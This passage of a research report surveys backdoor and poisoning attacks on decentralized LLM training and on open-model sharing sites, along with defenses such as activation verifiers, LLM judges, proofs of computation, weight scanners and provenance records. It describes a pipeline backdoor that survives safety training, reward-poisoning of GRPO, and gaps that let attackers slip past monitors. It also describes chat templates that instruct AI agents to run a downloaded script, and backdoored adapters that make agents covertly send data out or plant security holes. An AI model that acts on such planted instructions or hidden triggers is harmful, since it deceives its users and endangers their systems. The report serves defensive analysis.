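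The experiment used the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, split into four stages of four layers. The attacker held the second stage while the group fine-tuned the model on conversations about finance. With the trigger, the finished model complied with 94% of harmful requests. Fine-tuning without an attacker also weakened the model's refusals, but that model complied with only 20%. The attack had almost no effect on the model's error on finance conversations, which the other participants would be watching.

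Ersoy and colleagues then trained the finished model to refuse harmful requests, but the backdoor still worked more than 60% of the time. The same safety training erased the backdoor when the attacker had added the whole vector at the start of fine-tuning. Adding the vector gradually therefore made the backdoor harder to remove as well as harder to notice.

The attacker has to know which layers they will hold, or prepare a separate vector for every possible stage. The evidence comes from one small model, and no other machine held a copy of the attacker's stage. If several machines had held copies and averaged their updates, the others would have diluted the backdoor, and a robust aggregation rule could have compared the attacker's update with theirs. Ersoy and colleagues tested no defenses other than safety training.

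### Watching the signals between stages

A project could have a second machine repeat every calculation and compare the results. According to Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, this catches every attack they considered but halves the speed of training, from about 13,000 tokens a second to 6,500 in their comparison. Their own method, SENTINEL, repeats nothing. It places trusted machines called verifiers between the stages, and each verifier keeps a running average of the signals that pass through it:

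new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × mean of the latest signals

With β = 0.9, the value used for activations, an old average of 10 and a latest mean of 10.4 give a new average of 10.04. The verifier then measures how far each machine's signal lies from the running average and compares that distance with past distances. The standard version of the test sets its limit at the median past distance plus 1.5 times the gap between the quartiles. If a quarter of past distances were below 0.2, half below 0.3 and three quarters below 0.4, it flags a distance of 0.6 or more. SENTINEL adjusts the factor of 1.5 during training to keep false alarms rare, and uses four measures of distance because different attacks show up in different measures.

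A machine that exceeds the limit five times is banned, though 100 clean steps in a row cancel one violation. If the signal is extremely far beyond the limit, the ban is immediate. The verifier also flags the example as contaminated so that later verifiers don't penalize honest machines for processing it.

In one test, attackers sent activations from 100 steps earlier. When SENTINEL compared signals only with the current average, fewer than a quarter of the machines it flagged were malicious. With the running average, it caught every attacker and flagged no honest machines.

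The paper's introduction reports F1 scores consistently above 90% for SENTINEL. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged machines that were malicious, with recall, the share of malicious machines that were flagged. SENTINEL scored 100% against many single attacks, but lower on the harder tests.

| Model and machines | Attack | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, 128 machines | Mixed | 83.7% | 92.3% | 87.8% |
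| 0.6 billion, 128 machines | Reversed gradients | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.2 billion, 64 machines | Old activations | 37.5% | 100% | 54.5% |
| 1.2 billion, 64 machines | Noise added to activations | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 billion, 176 machines | Mixed, activations only | 94.9% | 68.6% | 79.6% |

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that the attacks SENTINEL misses do little damage, and they prove that undetected attackers can move the result only by an amount proportional to the detection limit. Their experiments mostly support this. In the largest run, the model's loss was 3.71 with attackers and 3.67 without them. Without verification, one attack on the 0.6-billion-parameter model raised its loss from 3.82 to 11.76. But some missed attacks had a noticeable effect. One that flipped the sign of 1% of the gradient entries raised the loss from 3.82 to 3.99, which makes perplexity about 19% higher.

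SENTINEL also requires the verifiers and the machines that hold the first and last stages to be honest. It assumes that every machine is honest during a warm-up period at the start of training, which lasted 1,000 of the 5,000 steps in the main experiments. Dolatabadi and colleagues expect whoever runs the project to supply the verifiers, which cost about 15 cents an hour each, compared with $1.21 for a machine that trains a stage.

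Each stage also needs an honest majority, which is harder to ensure than an honest majority overall. The experiments placed the same number of attackers in every stage, at most three out of eight. If a project assigned 48 attackers among 128 machines at random, about one stage in three would have at least four attackers out of eight. The paper proves a limit on how many attackers random assignment can safely handle, but the limit is useful only when stages are large. At 95% confidence, it allows 528 attackers among 1,600 machines in 16 stages of 100, but it gives no guarantee for stages of eight.

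Dolatabadi and colleagues designed SENTINEL against sabotage and list backdoors among the threats they leave to others. Ersoy and colleagues' backdoor would probably get past it. The trigger doesn't occur in ordinary training text, and the model's performance on that text hardly changed, so the attacker's activations may have looked normal. In a stage with only one machine, the running average would consist of the attacker's own signals.

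### One reward for a whole answer

In decentralized reinforcement learning with GRPO, every participant receives the others' answers and can read them. The weakness that Blagoev and colleagues exploited in *Hail to the Thief* is that the training method gives each answer a single score. GRPO compares the answers to one question with one another and calculates an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − average reward for the question) / standard deviation of those rewards

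Suppose three of twelve answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the other nine earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training then makes every word of a right answer more likely, in proportion to that advantage. If a right answer opens with "All hail to the thief", the model learns the phrase along with the solution, because the scoring rule checks only the format and the final result.

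Planted text has the most influence when it appears in about half of the answers to a question. If a share p of the answers contain it and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0, each planted answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). Multiplying by p gives the total influence, √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when p is one half. The total is still 80% as large when only a fifth of the answers contain the text. It falls to zero when all of them do, because an answer has a positive advantage only if its reward is above the average for that question.

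An attacker benefits from controlling all the answers to some questions, because no honest answers then compete with the poisoned ones. Blagoev and colleagues call training vertical when each participant picks questions and answers them alone, and horizontal when everyone contributes some answers to every question. Reducing the attackers' share of participants barely weakened an attack in vertical training, but attacks in horizontal training failed when that share was very low.

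The main experiments tested four attacks on models with 1.5 billion parameters, with one malicious participant among four. The table shows how often the honest participants' models picked up the behavior and how two defenses performed.

| Planted behavior | Result without a defense | Token check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase in the reasoning | Almost 100% within 40 steps | Stops it | Stops it |
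| "2 + 2 = 5" or "2 × 2 = 5" | About 90% | Doesn't stop it | Model unlearns it after about 50 steps |
| Code that uses the attacker's library | Over 50% | Stops it | Stops it |
| Needlessly long answers | Length more than doubles | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |

The code attack succeeded less often, partly because many programs didn't need anything from the library. It could still be the most dangerous of the four. The library does ordinary arithmetic during training, so a reviewer who ran the code then would find that it worked. The library's owner could replace it with something harmful after people start using the model.

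Keeping the correct results secret from participants doesn't prevent these attacks. In two further tests, the attacker generated several answers to each question, treated the most common result as correct, and did as well as before. Removing answers with unusual rewards isn't a solution either, because early in training the model needs to learn from rare correct answers.

### Screening the answers

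The token check works when all participants have identical models. Each participant runs incoming answers through their own copy and rejects any answer containing a token (a word or piece of a word) outside the 50 the model ranks most likely at that point. An unexpected slogan fails this test. The "5" in a false sum passes because a small model gives that error enough probability to keep it in the top 50, and the long answers pass because the shared model generated them.

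The judge is a separate language model that reads each answer and cancels its reward if anything looks malicious. It doesn't require participants to have identical models. Its results depended heavily on how Blagoev and colleagues set it up. A 14-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before deciding accepted 3.75% of answers with the inserted phrase, but it also rejected a quarter of good honest answers. Those answers would earn no reward, so training could make the model less likely to write similar ones. Without the reasoning step, the same judge accepted 95% of the honest answers but also 86% of the ones with the phrase. A 32-billion-parameter judge accepted 96% of honest answers and 37% of those with the phrase, often because it treated the phrase as too minor to mention.

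According to the paper's abstract, the defenses stop everything except the long answers. That is true of the judge only if 50 steps of false arithmetic count as acceptable, and it isn't true of the token check alone. A length limit would help against long answers, but each kind of task would need its own limit. None of the attackers tried to evade the defenses, for instance by adding text to make the judge approve an answer.

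Exact repetition would be a stronger check. A computer uses pseudorandom numbers to pick each word, and a starting number called a seed determines the whole sequence of those numbers. If everyone knows the seed, has the same model and uses software that gives identical results on different hardware, anyone can regenerate an answer and compare it word for word. Blagoev and colleagues, two of whom work at the decentralized computing company Gensyn, propose this check but did not build it. They point to Verde, a system that includes such reproducible operations and settles disputes about whether a machine ran a machine learning program correctly.

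The project has to choose the seed, though, because an attacker who could choose it could try many seeds and submit whichever answer served them best. Exact repetition is also impractical when participants train different models, because a checker would need a copy of every participant's model. SAPO, another decentralized method that Blagoev and colleagues describe, allows participants to train different models.

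### What a proof of computation covers

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a real project in which Prime Intellect, a company that organizes training over the internet, used a kind of proof that takes less computation. Strangers' machines generated the answers for the reinforcement learning of a model with 32 billion parameters. Prime Intellect kept the training itself on trusted machines, so no stranger could change the weights directly.

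The company's proof system, TOPLOC, checks that a machine really used the assigned model:

1. As the model writes, the stranger's machine records a short fingerprint of its internal calculations for every 32 tokens. This slows writing by about 1%.
2. The machine sends the answer and its fingerprints to a trusted validator.
3. The validator runs the finished text through the correct model. This is up to 100 times faster than writing it, because the model can process all the words at once.
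4. The validator compares its own calculations with the fingerprints, allowing for small differences between graphics cards.

*TOPLOC* (2025) reports that its method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision in tests, without a false alarm. But someone could write a text by other means, run it through the correct model and obtain valid fingerprints. INTELLECT-2's validators therefore also looked for words that the model would rarely have chosen and for answers that ended suspiciously early. They checked that each machine had answered its assigned questions, so attackers couldn't choose their own as they can in vertical training. They also required reported rewards to lie within set limits, but these limits alone wouldn't reveal a wrong answer reported as correct.

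These checks are mainly designed to catch contributors who cheat to save money, such as by running a smaller model and collecting the full payment. Poisoning doesn't always require that kind of cheating. In the attack with long answers, the attacker asked the shared model each question 80 times and submitted the longest answer with the highest reward. The assigned model wrote every answer, so the fingerprints would be valid. The harm comes from how the attacker chose among the answers, which fingerprints don't cover. INTELLECT-2 also rewarded answers according to their length, which may limit this attack, but an attacker could select for some other quality.

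A proof of computation does protect against attackers who depart from the agreed procedure. In the pipeline backdoor, for example, the attacker adds numbers that training did not produce to the weights, so repeating the stage's updates on a second machine should reveal the difference. But if the poison is in the training data, a machine that follows the procedure will process it correctly and pass any such test.

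### Paying for useful updates

Covenant AI, formerly called Templar, checks whether a contribution helps the model rather than how a machine produced it. Its method, Gauntlet, pays anonymous participants in cryptocurrency according to how useful their updates are. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes its first live run, which trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters. By March 2026, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues had used Gauntlet to train a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (*Covenant-72B*, 2026). The larger model scored 67.1% on a standard test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama-2-70B.

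This was pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model. Participants did send comparable updates, so a robust rule was possible, but the project relied mainly on a validator. In each round, the validator applies some of the updates to the model and measures how much each one lowers the loss on a small sample of text assigned to that participant and on a small sample of other text. An update that helps more on the other text gets a negative score, since the participant has probably copied someone else's work. The validator keeps a long-term rating for each participant, picks the best updates, scales them relative to their median length and averages them.

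Scaling prevents anyone from multiplying an update by 100 to take over the model. The loss test rejects random or useless updates but is unlikely to catch a backdoor, since the text samples probably don't contain the trigger. *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) reports about 20 participants, so each would supply around 5% of the average. Each participant needed at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips, which makes false identities expensive but not impossible.

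Covenant AI fine-tuned the model for conversation after the open run ended. That gave Covenant AI a chance to correct bad behavior, though safety training did not reliably remove the backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues planted.

The validator and the network that coordinates it also need to be trustworthy. In April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor, the blockchain network on which it had trained the model. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor of promising that nobody would have control while leaving it with one person. The dispute was about governance rather than poisoning, but an open project can still depend on an aggregator that participants cannot check.

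### Pipelines run by volunteers

Pluralis, the company whose researchers developed SENTINEL, trains models in pipelines that anyone can join. Its first public run used more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards to train a 7.5-billion-parameter model in September 2025. Snewin acknowledges in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that this run had only "a weak form of verification", which checked that participants were running the right code. Checks on each stage and Byzantine-tolerant training were still to come.

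Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists two later runs, an 8-billion-parameter model in May 2026 and a 13-billion-parameter one in September. Before the September run, central machines called trainers passed activations from stage to stage, and SENTINEL's design puts its verifiers on those machines. In the new system, participants send activations directly to one another, which removes a bottleneck but also the natural place for a trusted verifier. The new system signs its coordination records, which can show who wrote a record but not whether that participant tampered with its activations.

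Outside contributors may have had limited influence on these models so far. At one point in the 8-billion-parameter run, Pluralis's public dashboard showed that the company supplied 92% of the computing power and outsiders 8%. That split is a useful safeguard as long as the company's machines are spread over every stage. It would offer little protection if outsiders held most of one stage, since Ersoy and colleagues needed only one stage of four for their attack.

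Other projects limit who can join. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* describes pipeline training at the scale of 100 billion parameters and leaves open participation for later. According to *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, Nous Research used its Psyche network to post-train Hermes 4.3, which it has released. An earlier Psyche run accepted only approved participants, according to Lidin and colleagues. Approval makes it harder for one person to join under many names, but a single approved participant could still carry out the pipeline attack alone.

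Researchers worked on secure training among strangers well before these projects. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, which Gorbunov and colleagues first released in 2021, is part of the research on robust averaging of updates. Dolatabadi and colleagues list it as tested with 43.75% malicious participants, a larger share than in any of their own experiments. They note that these methods protect only the step where machines average their updates. When they added Krum or Bulyan at that step, SENTINEL still had to check the activations separately, and its F1 scores were 87% and 83%.

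## What this means for sites and projects that share open models

A volunteer training project usually has an intermediary, such as a company or a validator, that can reject contributions before they reach the model. A model-sharing site such as Hugging Face stores what people upload, but no central party combines the uploads. Users combine models on their own computers, two or three at a time.

The theorems about robust aggregation rules hardly apply to a site that shares models, because they assume a server that receives n updates in every round, of which at most f are malicious. Suppose one model in a million on a site contains a backdoor. Any robust rule could handle that share, but nobody combines a million models. If a user merges the backdoored model with one other, half of the models are malicious, and no rule can help.

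A server that trains a model in rounds can exclude a malicious contributor from the next round once it catches them, and go back to a saved copy of the model. A site has no rounds, and although it can delete a file, it can't delete the copies that people have already downloaded or the models they have made from them. It also has little time to act. Hugging Face reports that interest in a model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, so a backdoor found after three months will already have done most of its spreading.

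### Counting models and tracing their parents

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) found that users created 100,576 of Hugging Face's models in 2022 and 1,145,805 in 2025. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) counted 3,273,389 public models on 26 November 2026, 7,710 more than the site had listed three days earlier. That is about 2,600 new models a day, too many for anyone to test by hand.

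People use few of the open models on sharing sites. Erfan and colleagues found that only 97,940 of the 2.9 million models in their snapshot, about 3%, had more than 100 downloads. Hugging Face's own figures suggest a much larger share, probably because they cover all downloads and the study counted only recent ones.

Adapters and merges are harder to count. According to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), uploaders leave blank more than half of the fields for a model's license and how it reuses another model. A count based on those fields would miss many adapters and merges.

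Most of the site's models also have no documented parent, and records of training data have similar gaps. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) studied 152,246 models, comprising those that at least one user had "liked" by August 2025 and the ancestors they named. The study could link only 39,942 of them, or about 26%, to an identifiable training dataset, even counting datasets named by a model's ancestors. The records contained 12,514 different dataset names, and the study could not match 2,321 of them to a dataset on the site.

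Applications also often fail to record where their models came from. Even when a model came with a full license and copyright notice, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept the notice. So a company could read a warning about a poisoned model without knowing that its own software contained it.

Developers who build on other people's models know about this problem. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), they asked for documentation and the declaration of parent models to be compulsory. The people who publish models preferred changes that would save them work. Tracing a model's ancestry "remains aspirational" for most participants in the study.

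### The scan of November 2026

Düzgün, a security researcher, searched all 3,273,389 models for malware and found five malicious ones, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. All five were GGUF files, the usual format for running a language model at home. A GGUF file normally contains the model's weights and a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. The template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window.

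An account called Mir2k uploaded two of the models on 22 and 24 November. Each file had a Windows program after the end of the weights, in a part that the software that loads models does not read. The templates were harmless until 26 November, when the account replaced them with ones that told the model to begin every answer with a command. Loading the model did not start the hidden program, but anyone who copied and ran the command would start it. The program steals passwords, records keystrokes and mines cryptocurrency.

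The other three models came from an account called timdedid. When the user's latest message contained the words "What is", their template added a fake system instruction telling any AI agent that could run commands on the computer to download and run a script. The attack works much like a backdoor, with a trigger and a hidden behavior, but the attacker wrote it in readable text instead of training it into the weights.

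Hugging Face had disabled all five models by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German report on the case. An identical copy of one file was still available that day on Ollama, another site for sharing models, where it had 173 downloads. Nobody knows how many computers the malware infected. The title of Düzgün's article refers to more than 2,400 victims, but Düzgün acknowledges in the text that the site counts downloads, not people.

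Two other cases from 2026 were similar. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of an OpenAI model that reached more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. The malware was in a script that came with the model. In *Malicious ML Model Report*, Ali (2026) found two files that posed as LoRA weights and ran commands on the user's computer as soon as someone loaded them.

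In all these cases, the harmful part was outside the weights. A scan like Düzgün's can read templates and check a file for anything that doesn't belong there, but it can't recognize a weight backdoor, which consists of ordinary numbers where numbers belong. The five malicious models therefore don't show how many models on the site have poisoned weights. Düzgün also published a tool that rebuilds a clean file, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so any backdoor in them would remain.

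### Has anyone found a malicious backdoor in public weights?

No confirmed attack of this kind appears to be on record. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, an article from a security company, states that such an attack "has already happened in the wild" and gives PoisonGPT as the example. But PoisonGPT was a 2023 demonstration. Its makers put it on a public site to show that a model that inserted lies could look just like the real one.

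Finding a trigger in a model does not prove that someone attacked it. Some developers plant a trigger as a fingerprint so that they can later recognize their own model. Some public models also contain triggers that researchers know about. The Gaperon models, for example, switch language when a prompt contains certain triggers, and *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) used these models to study how backdoors work.

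Recent demonstrations have moved from odd answers to harmful actions. Red Hat (2026), a software company, reproduced a demonstration in which a LoRA adapter made an AI agent secretly send out confidential data while writing a normal reply. The data were invented, and the agent's sending tool only wrote to a local file. In a conference talk in November, Khobare and Kamble (2026) presented an adapter for programmers that wrote good code until a trigger word appeared, then added security holes that looked like accidents. They needed only one consumer graphics card to make it.

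The lack of known attacks is weak evidence of safety, because few people are looking for them. Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that users may deploy a model without checking its weights or behavior. Even comparing a model with its original often wouldn't show whether it has a backdoor. According to Harabor, Ye and colleagues in *Ghost Hunt*, more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names. All of them differ from their originals because someone removed their refusals, and the same change could include a backdoor.

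Criminals may also have had little reason to plant backdoors in model weights. A trojan steals passwords from any computer it runs on, but a backdoor helps an attacker only if the trigger reaches the model and the model can then do something the attacker wants. Agents that read email and run commands meet both conditions far more often than chatbots do.

### Safe file formats and scanning

Some file formats can run code when a user loads them. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, a page about one of the site's security tools, gives pickle, a general format for Python data, as the main example. Safetensors, a format made for model weights, cannot run code, and its loader rejects any file with extra data after the weights. Safetensors would have stopped Ali's fake adapter and the program that Mir2k attached to its models. It would not have stopped the malicious templates, because a Safetensors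 model keeps its template in a separate file. Converting a model to Safetensors takes the uploader very little effort and doesn't limit who can publish or what they can publish.

Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists scans for malware, unsafe pickle files and leaked secrets such as passwords, as well as scanners from two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog. Since October 2025, the site has also shown results from the scanning service VirusTotal (VirusTotal, 2025). Uploaders and users don't pay for these scans. Hugging Face bears part of the cost, and the security companies presumably gain publicity and data by providing their scanners.

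The scans have large gaps. Hugging Face's own malware scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, as KIberblick points out, and a model with seven billion parameters takes up 3.5 gigabytes even at four bits per weight. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the Mir2k files. A warning also doesn't necessarily block downloads. When Ali reported the fake adapter, the site had already marked it as unsafe, but people could still download it.

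These scans look for malware, so they don't detect weight backdoors. A site could add a scanner that does, though the adapter scanners described earlier were reliable mainly on the kinds of backdoor used to build them. Microsoft (2026) has developed one for whole models. It relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorize the examples that poisoned them:

1. The scanner prompts the model so that it repeats fragments of its training data.
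2. It picks out short pieces of these fragments as possible triggers.
3. It measures how each piece affects the model's attention and how predictable the output becomes, then ranks the pieces by how suspicious they are.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reported few false alarms. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor that writes insecure code in many different ways, like the one Khobare and Kamble presented, is harder to find.

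Tanveer's scanner gave less useful results. It labeled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" but labeled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious", so that label did not distinguish the fifth from the clean ones.

False alarms don't have to make weight scanning impractical. At the 1% rate assumed earlier, a scanner would wrongly flag about 26 of the 2,600 new models each day, and a company of Hugging Face's size could investigate that many. The harm to openness depends on what happens to a flagged model. An honest uploader would lose some downloads because of a warning label, but could lose months of work if the model were removed automatically.

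### Signed records of where a model came from

A digital signature shows who published a file, and a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, shows whether anyone has changed it since. Both help against impersonation. The fake copy would have failed a check for OpenAI's signature, and a model like PoisonGPT would also have failed a signature check. A user who had tested one version of a Mir2k model and accepted only files matching its hash would not have received the new template. But a hash check would have missed the hidden trojan because, according to KIberblick, a hash shows that a file is unchanged, not that it is harmless.

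Other systems record how a model was made. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, which produces a signed list during training of the datasets, settings and software used, and AICert, which uses special hardware to tie the training settings and data to the finished model. Such a record would reveal if an attacker had altered the weights after training. It would not reveal poison in the training data, but once someone discovered that a dataset was poisoned, the records would show which models had been trained on it.

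A good record takes much less work for a merge. Merging involves no training, so anyone who has the parent models, the coefficients and any random seed can repeat it and compare the result with the published file. A site could ask for these details with every merge. A match would prove only that the uploader added nothing. The parents could still contain backdoors, and the colluding adapters described earlier would pass the check because the harm comes from the merge itself.

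Most of the burden of these systems falls on uploaders. Naming a parent model takes seconds, but hardware-backed records require equipment that many hobbyists don't own. A site that demanded such records would shut out many of the people who adapt models. Requiring uploaders to name parent models seems a better first step, even though an attacker can lie. *Spanner* and similar methods estimate ancestry from the weights, so a site could check at least some declarations.

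Sites also need ancestry records to make a takedown effective. A site that finds a backdoor in a popular model can warn the makers of models derived from it only if it knows which models those are.

### Testing the finished model and limiting what it can do

A user can find out whether a merged model has lost its refusals by sending it about ten harmful requests. This takes minutes and restricts nobody's freedom to publish. It does little to detect a backdoor with an unknown trigger, because "evaluations only sample behavior," as Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* observes.

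Some better tools are becoming available. Khobare and Kamble announced a free kit that programmers can use before merging an adapter. It combines test questions with checks of the weights. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes a two-stage check with the same purpose. Whoever runs the model must spend time on such tests, and small users are the least likely to do so.

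Red Hat's demonstration shows that reading the answers isn't enough when a model can act. The agent's reply was normal, and only a record of its actions would have revealed that it was sending data. Limiting an agent's actions can help even if every test misses the backdoor, because an agent that can't contact unknown addresses can't send files to them. Such limits also make the agent less capable. Red Hat sells products that enforce them, so it has an interest in recommending them, but the principle doesn't depend on any particular product.

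### Limiting who may contribute

Stricter rules for new accounts might have hindered the November attacks. On 22 November, a new account called Mir2k created 14 repositories. ThreatRoundup reports that 12 of them were empty placeholders named after models people were waiting for. A site could delay a new account's uploads or keep them out of search results for a few weeks. A patient attacker could get around this by publishing good adapters first.

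Requiring contributors to verify their identity would reduce openness the most, and the burden would fall on honest newcomers. By Hugging Face's own figures, individuals and loosely organized groups account for about half of all downloads on the site over the past four years. Many use pseudonyms, and some would stop contributing if they had to prove who they were. A label for verified accounts would do less harm than a ban on unverified ones, though it would also protect fewer people.

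A site could instead restrict certain kinds of model. All five malicious models in Düzgün's scan were advertised as uncensored, so a ban on uncensored models would remove a popular kind of bait, but also thousands of models that work as described. Hugging Face already has trouble applying a narrower rule. Its policy prohibits models designed for cyberattacks, and in early October 2026 it took down one with "offensive cyber" in its name. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found others still online that were openly advertised for the same purpose. The company did not answer questions about the difference in treatment. A rule against backdoors would be even harder to enforce, because backdoored models aren't advertised as such.

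Training projects need far fewer people than sites do, so they can restrict entry more easily. They also have a fixed list of participants and can keep every contribution, so they can trace a problem to its source. But once a project publishes its model, users have to trust the project's account of how it was made, as with any other upload.

### Retraining on trusted data

Someone who suspects a backdoor can train the model further on clean examples, but this does not reliably remove it. Both the Merge Hijacking backdoor and the pipeline backdoor described earlier survived such training. Microsoft cites similar results from Anthropic, where several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors.

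Changing the model's internal calculations while it runs has not worked much better. Harabor and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to eight billion parameters. Pushing the calculations in a direction that earlier work had linked to hidden behavior worked no better than pushing them in random directions. A direction calculated from the trigger was more effective, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little need for this method.

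A more dependable repair is to discard the suspect contribution and start again from the last trusted model. This works for an adapter or a merge if the user knows what went into it, but the user loses whatever skill the contribution provided. If the base model itself is suspect, someone has to train a new one instead, which very few organizations can afford. Retraining without the poison is at least possible when developers publish their data. Ai2 (2026), a research institute, releases the training data for its models as well as the weights, so outsiders can search the data for poison and leave it out of a new run.

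### Does openness make models safer?

Supporters of open weights argue that anyone can inspect and repair a public model. Several of the methods above depend on that access. Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that a company offers only through its own servers. People who had no part in making the models produced its results and those of most adapter scanners.

In one case, an outsider could read the trigger from the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares a suspect model with a trusted version and with a collection of clean fine-tuned models, then ranks every token in the vocabulary by how unusual the changes connected with it are. One of the trigger's tokens often ranked first out of 49,152 or more. But an attacker who knew the method could train the model to evade it without weakening the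 backdoor.

The paper supports both sides of the argument. Public weights make this kind of examination possible, but attackers can also learn from public methods what to avoid. They can run the same scanners on their own models as many times as they like before uploading them.

Critics argue that the right to inspect a model achieves little if few people use it. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* criticizes sites for hosting models with minimal vetting, and SC Media points out that nobody has to track or verify adapters. Trend Micro and many of the other companies that warn about these risks sell security products, but the history of the template attack supports their argument. Pillar Security described the attack in July 2025 and noted that anyone who reads a template can spot the added instructions, but sixteen months passed before Düzgün's scan found it in real attacks.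 However, one outsider was able to check the whole site, and Hugging Face disabled the malicious models within three days.

That success depended on the templates being readable. A weight file contains billions of numbers, and an outsider needs a theory of what a backdoor looks like to search them for one. Openness is therefore a strong safeguard against malware in model files but a much weaker one against backdoors in weights. Keeping the weights secret would not solve the problem, because a closed model can also contain a backdoor, and only its owner can look for it.

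### Who is responsible?

Uploaders can disappear, and the people who merge their models often don't know what those models contain. The hosting site is the only party that is easy to find and receives every upload. In September 2026, NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and said it had more than 18 million users. NVIDIA could pay to scan weights, at least for the most popular models.

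The law places few duties on most people who modify models. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, with lighter duties for many open models. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission generally counted someone who modifies such a model as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training a LoRA adapter takes far less than that, and merging takes almost none. The threshold is sensible for hobbyists, but someone can also plant a backdoor with very little computing power and stay below it.

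The EU's Digital Services Act requires sites to give users a way to report illegal content. It protects them from liability for illegal material they don't know about, as long as they act quickly once they learn of it. This works for a trojan, which a researcher can identify and report, but it gives sites little reason to search for backdoors in a model's weights.

In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, recommended that the government monitor the risks of open weights but not restrict their release. Such monitoring would need better records than sites now keep, because a government can't trace a poisoned model's descendants if most models are listed without a parent model.
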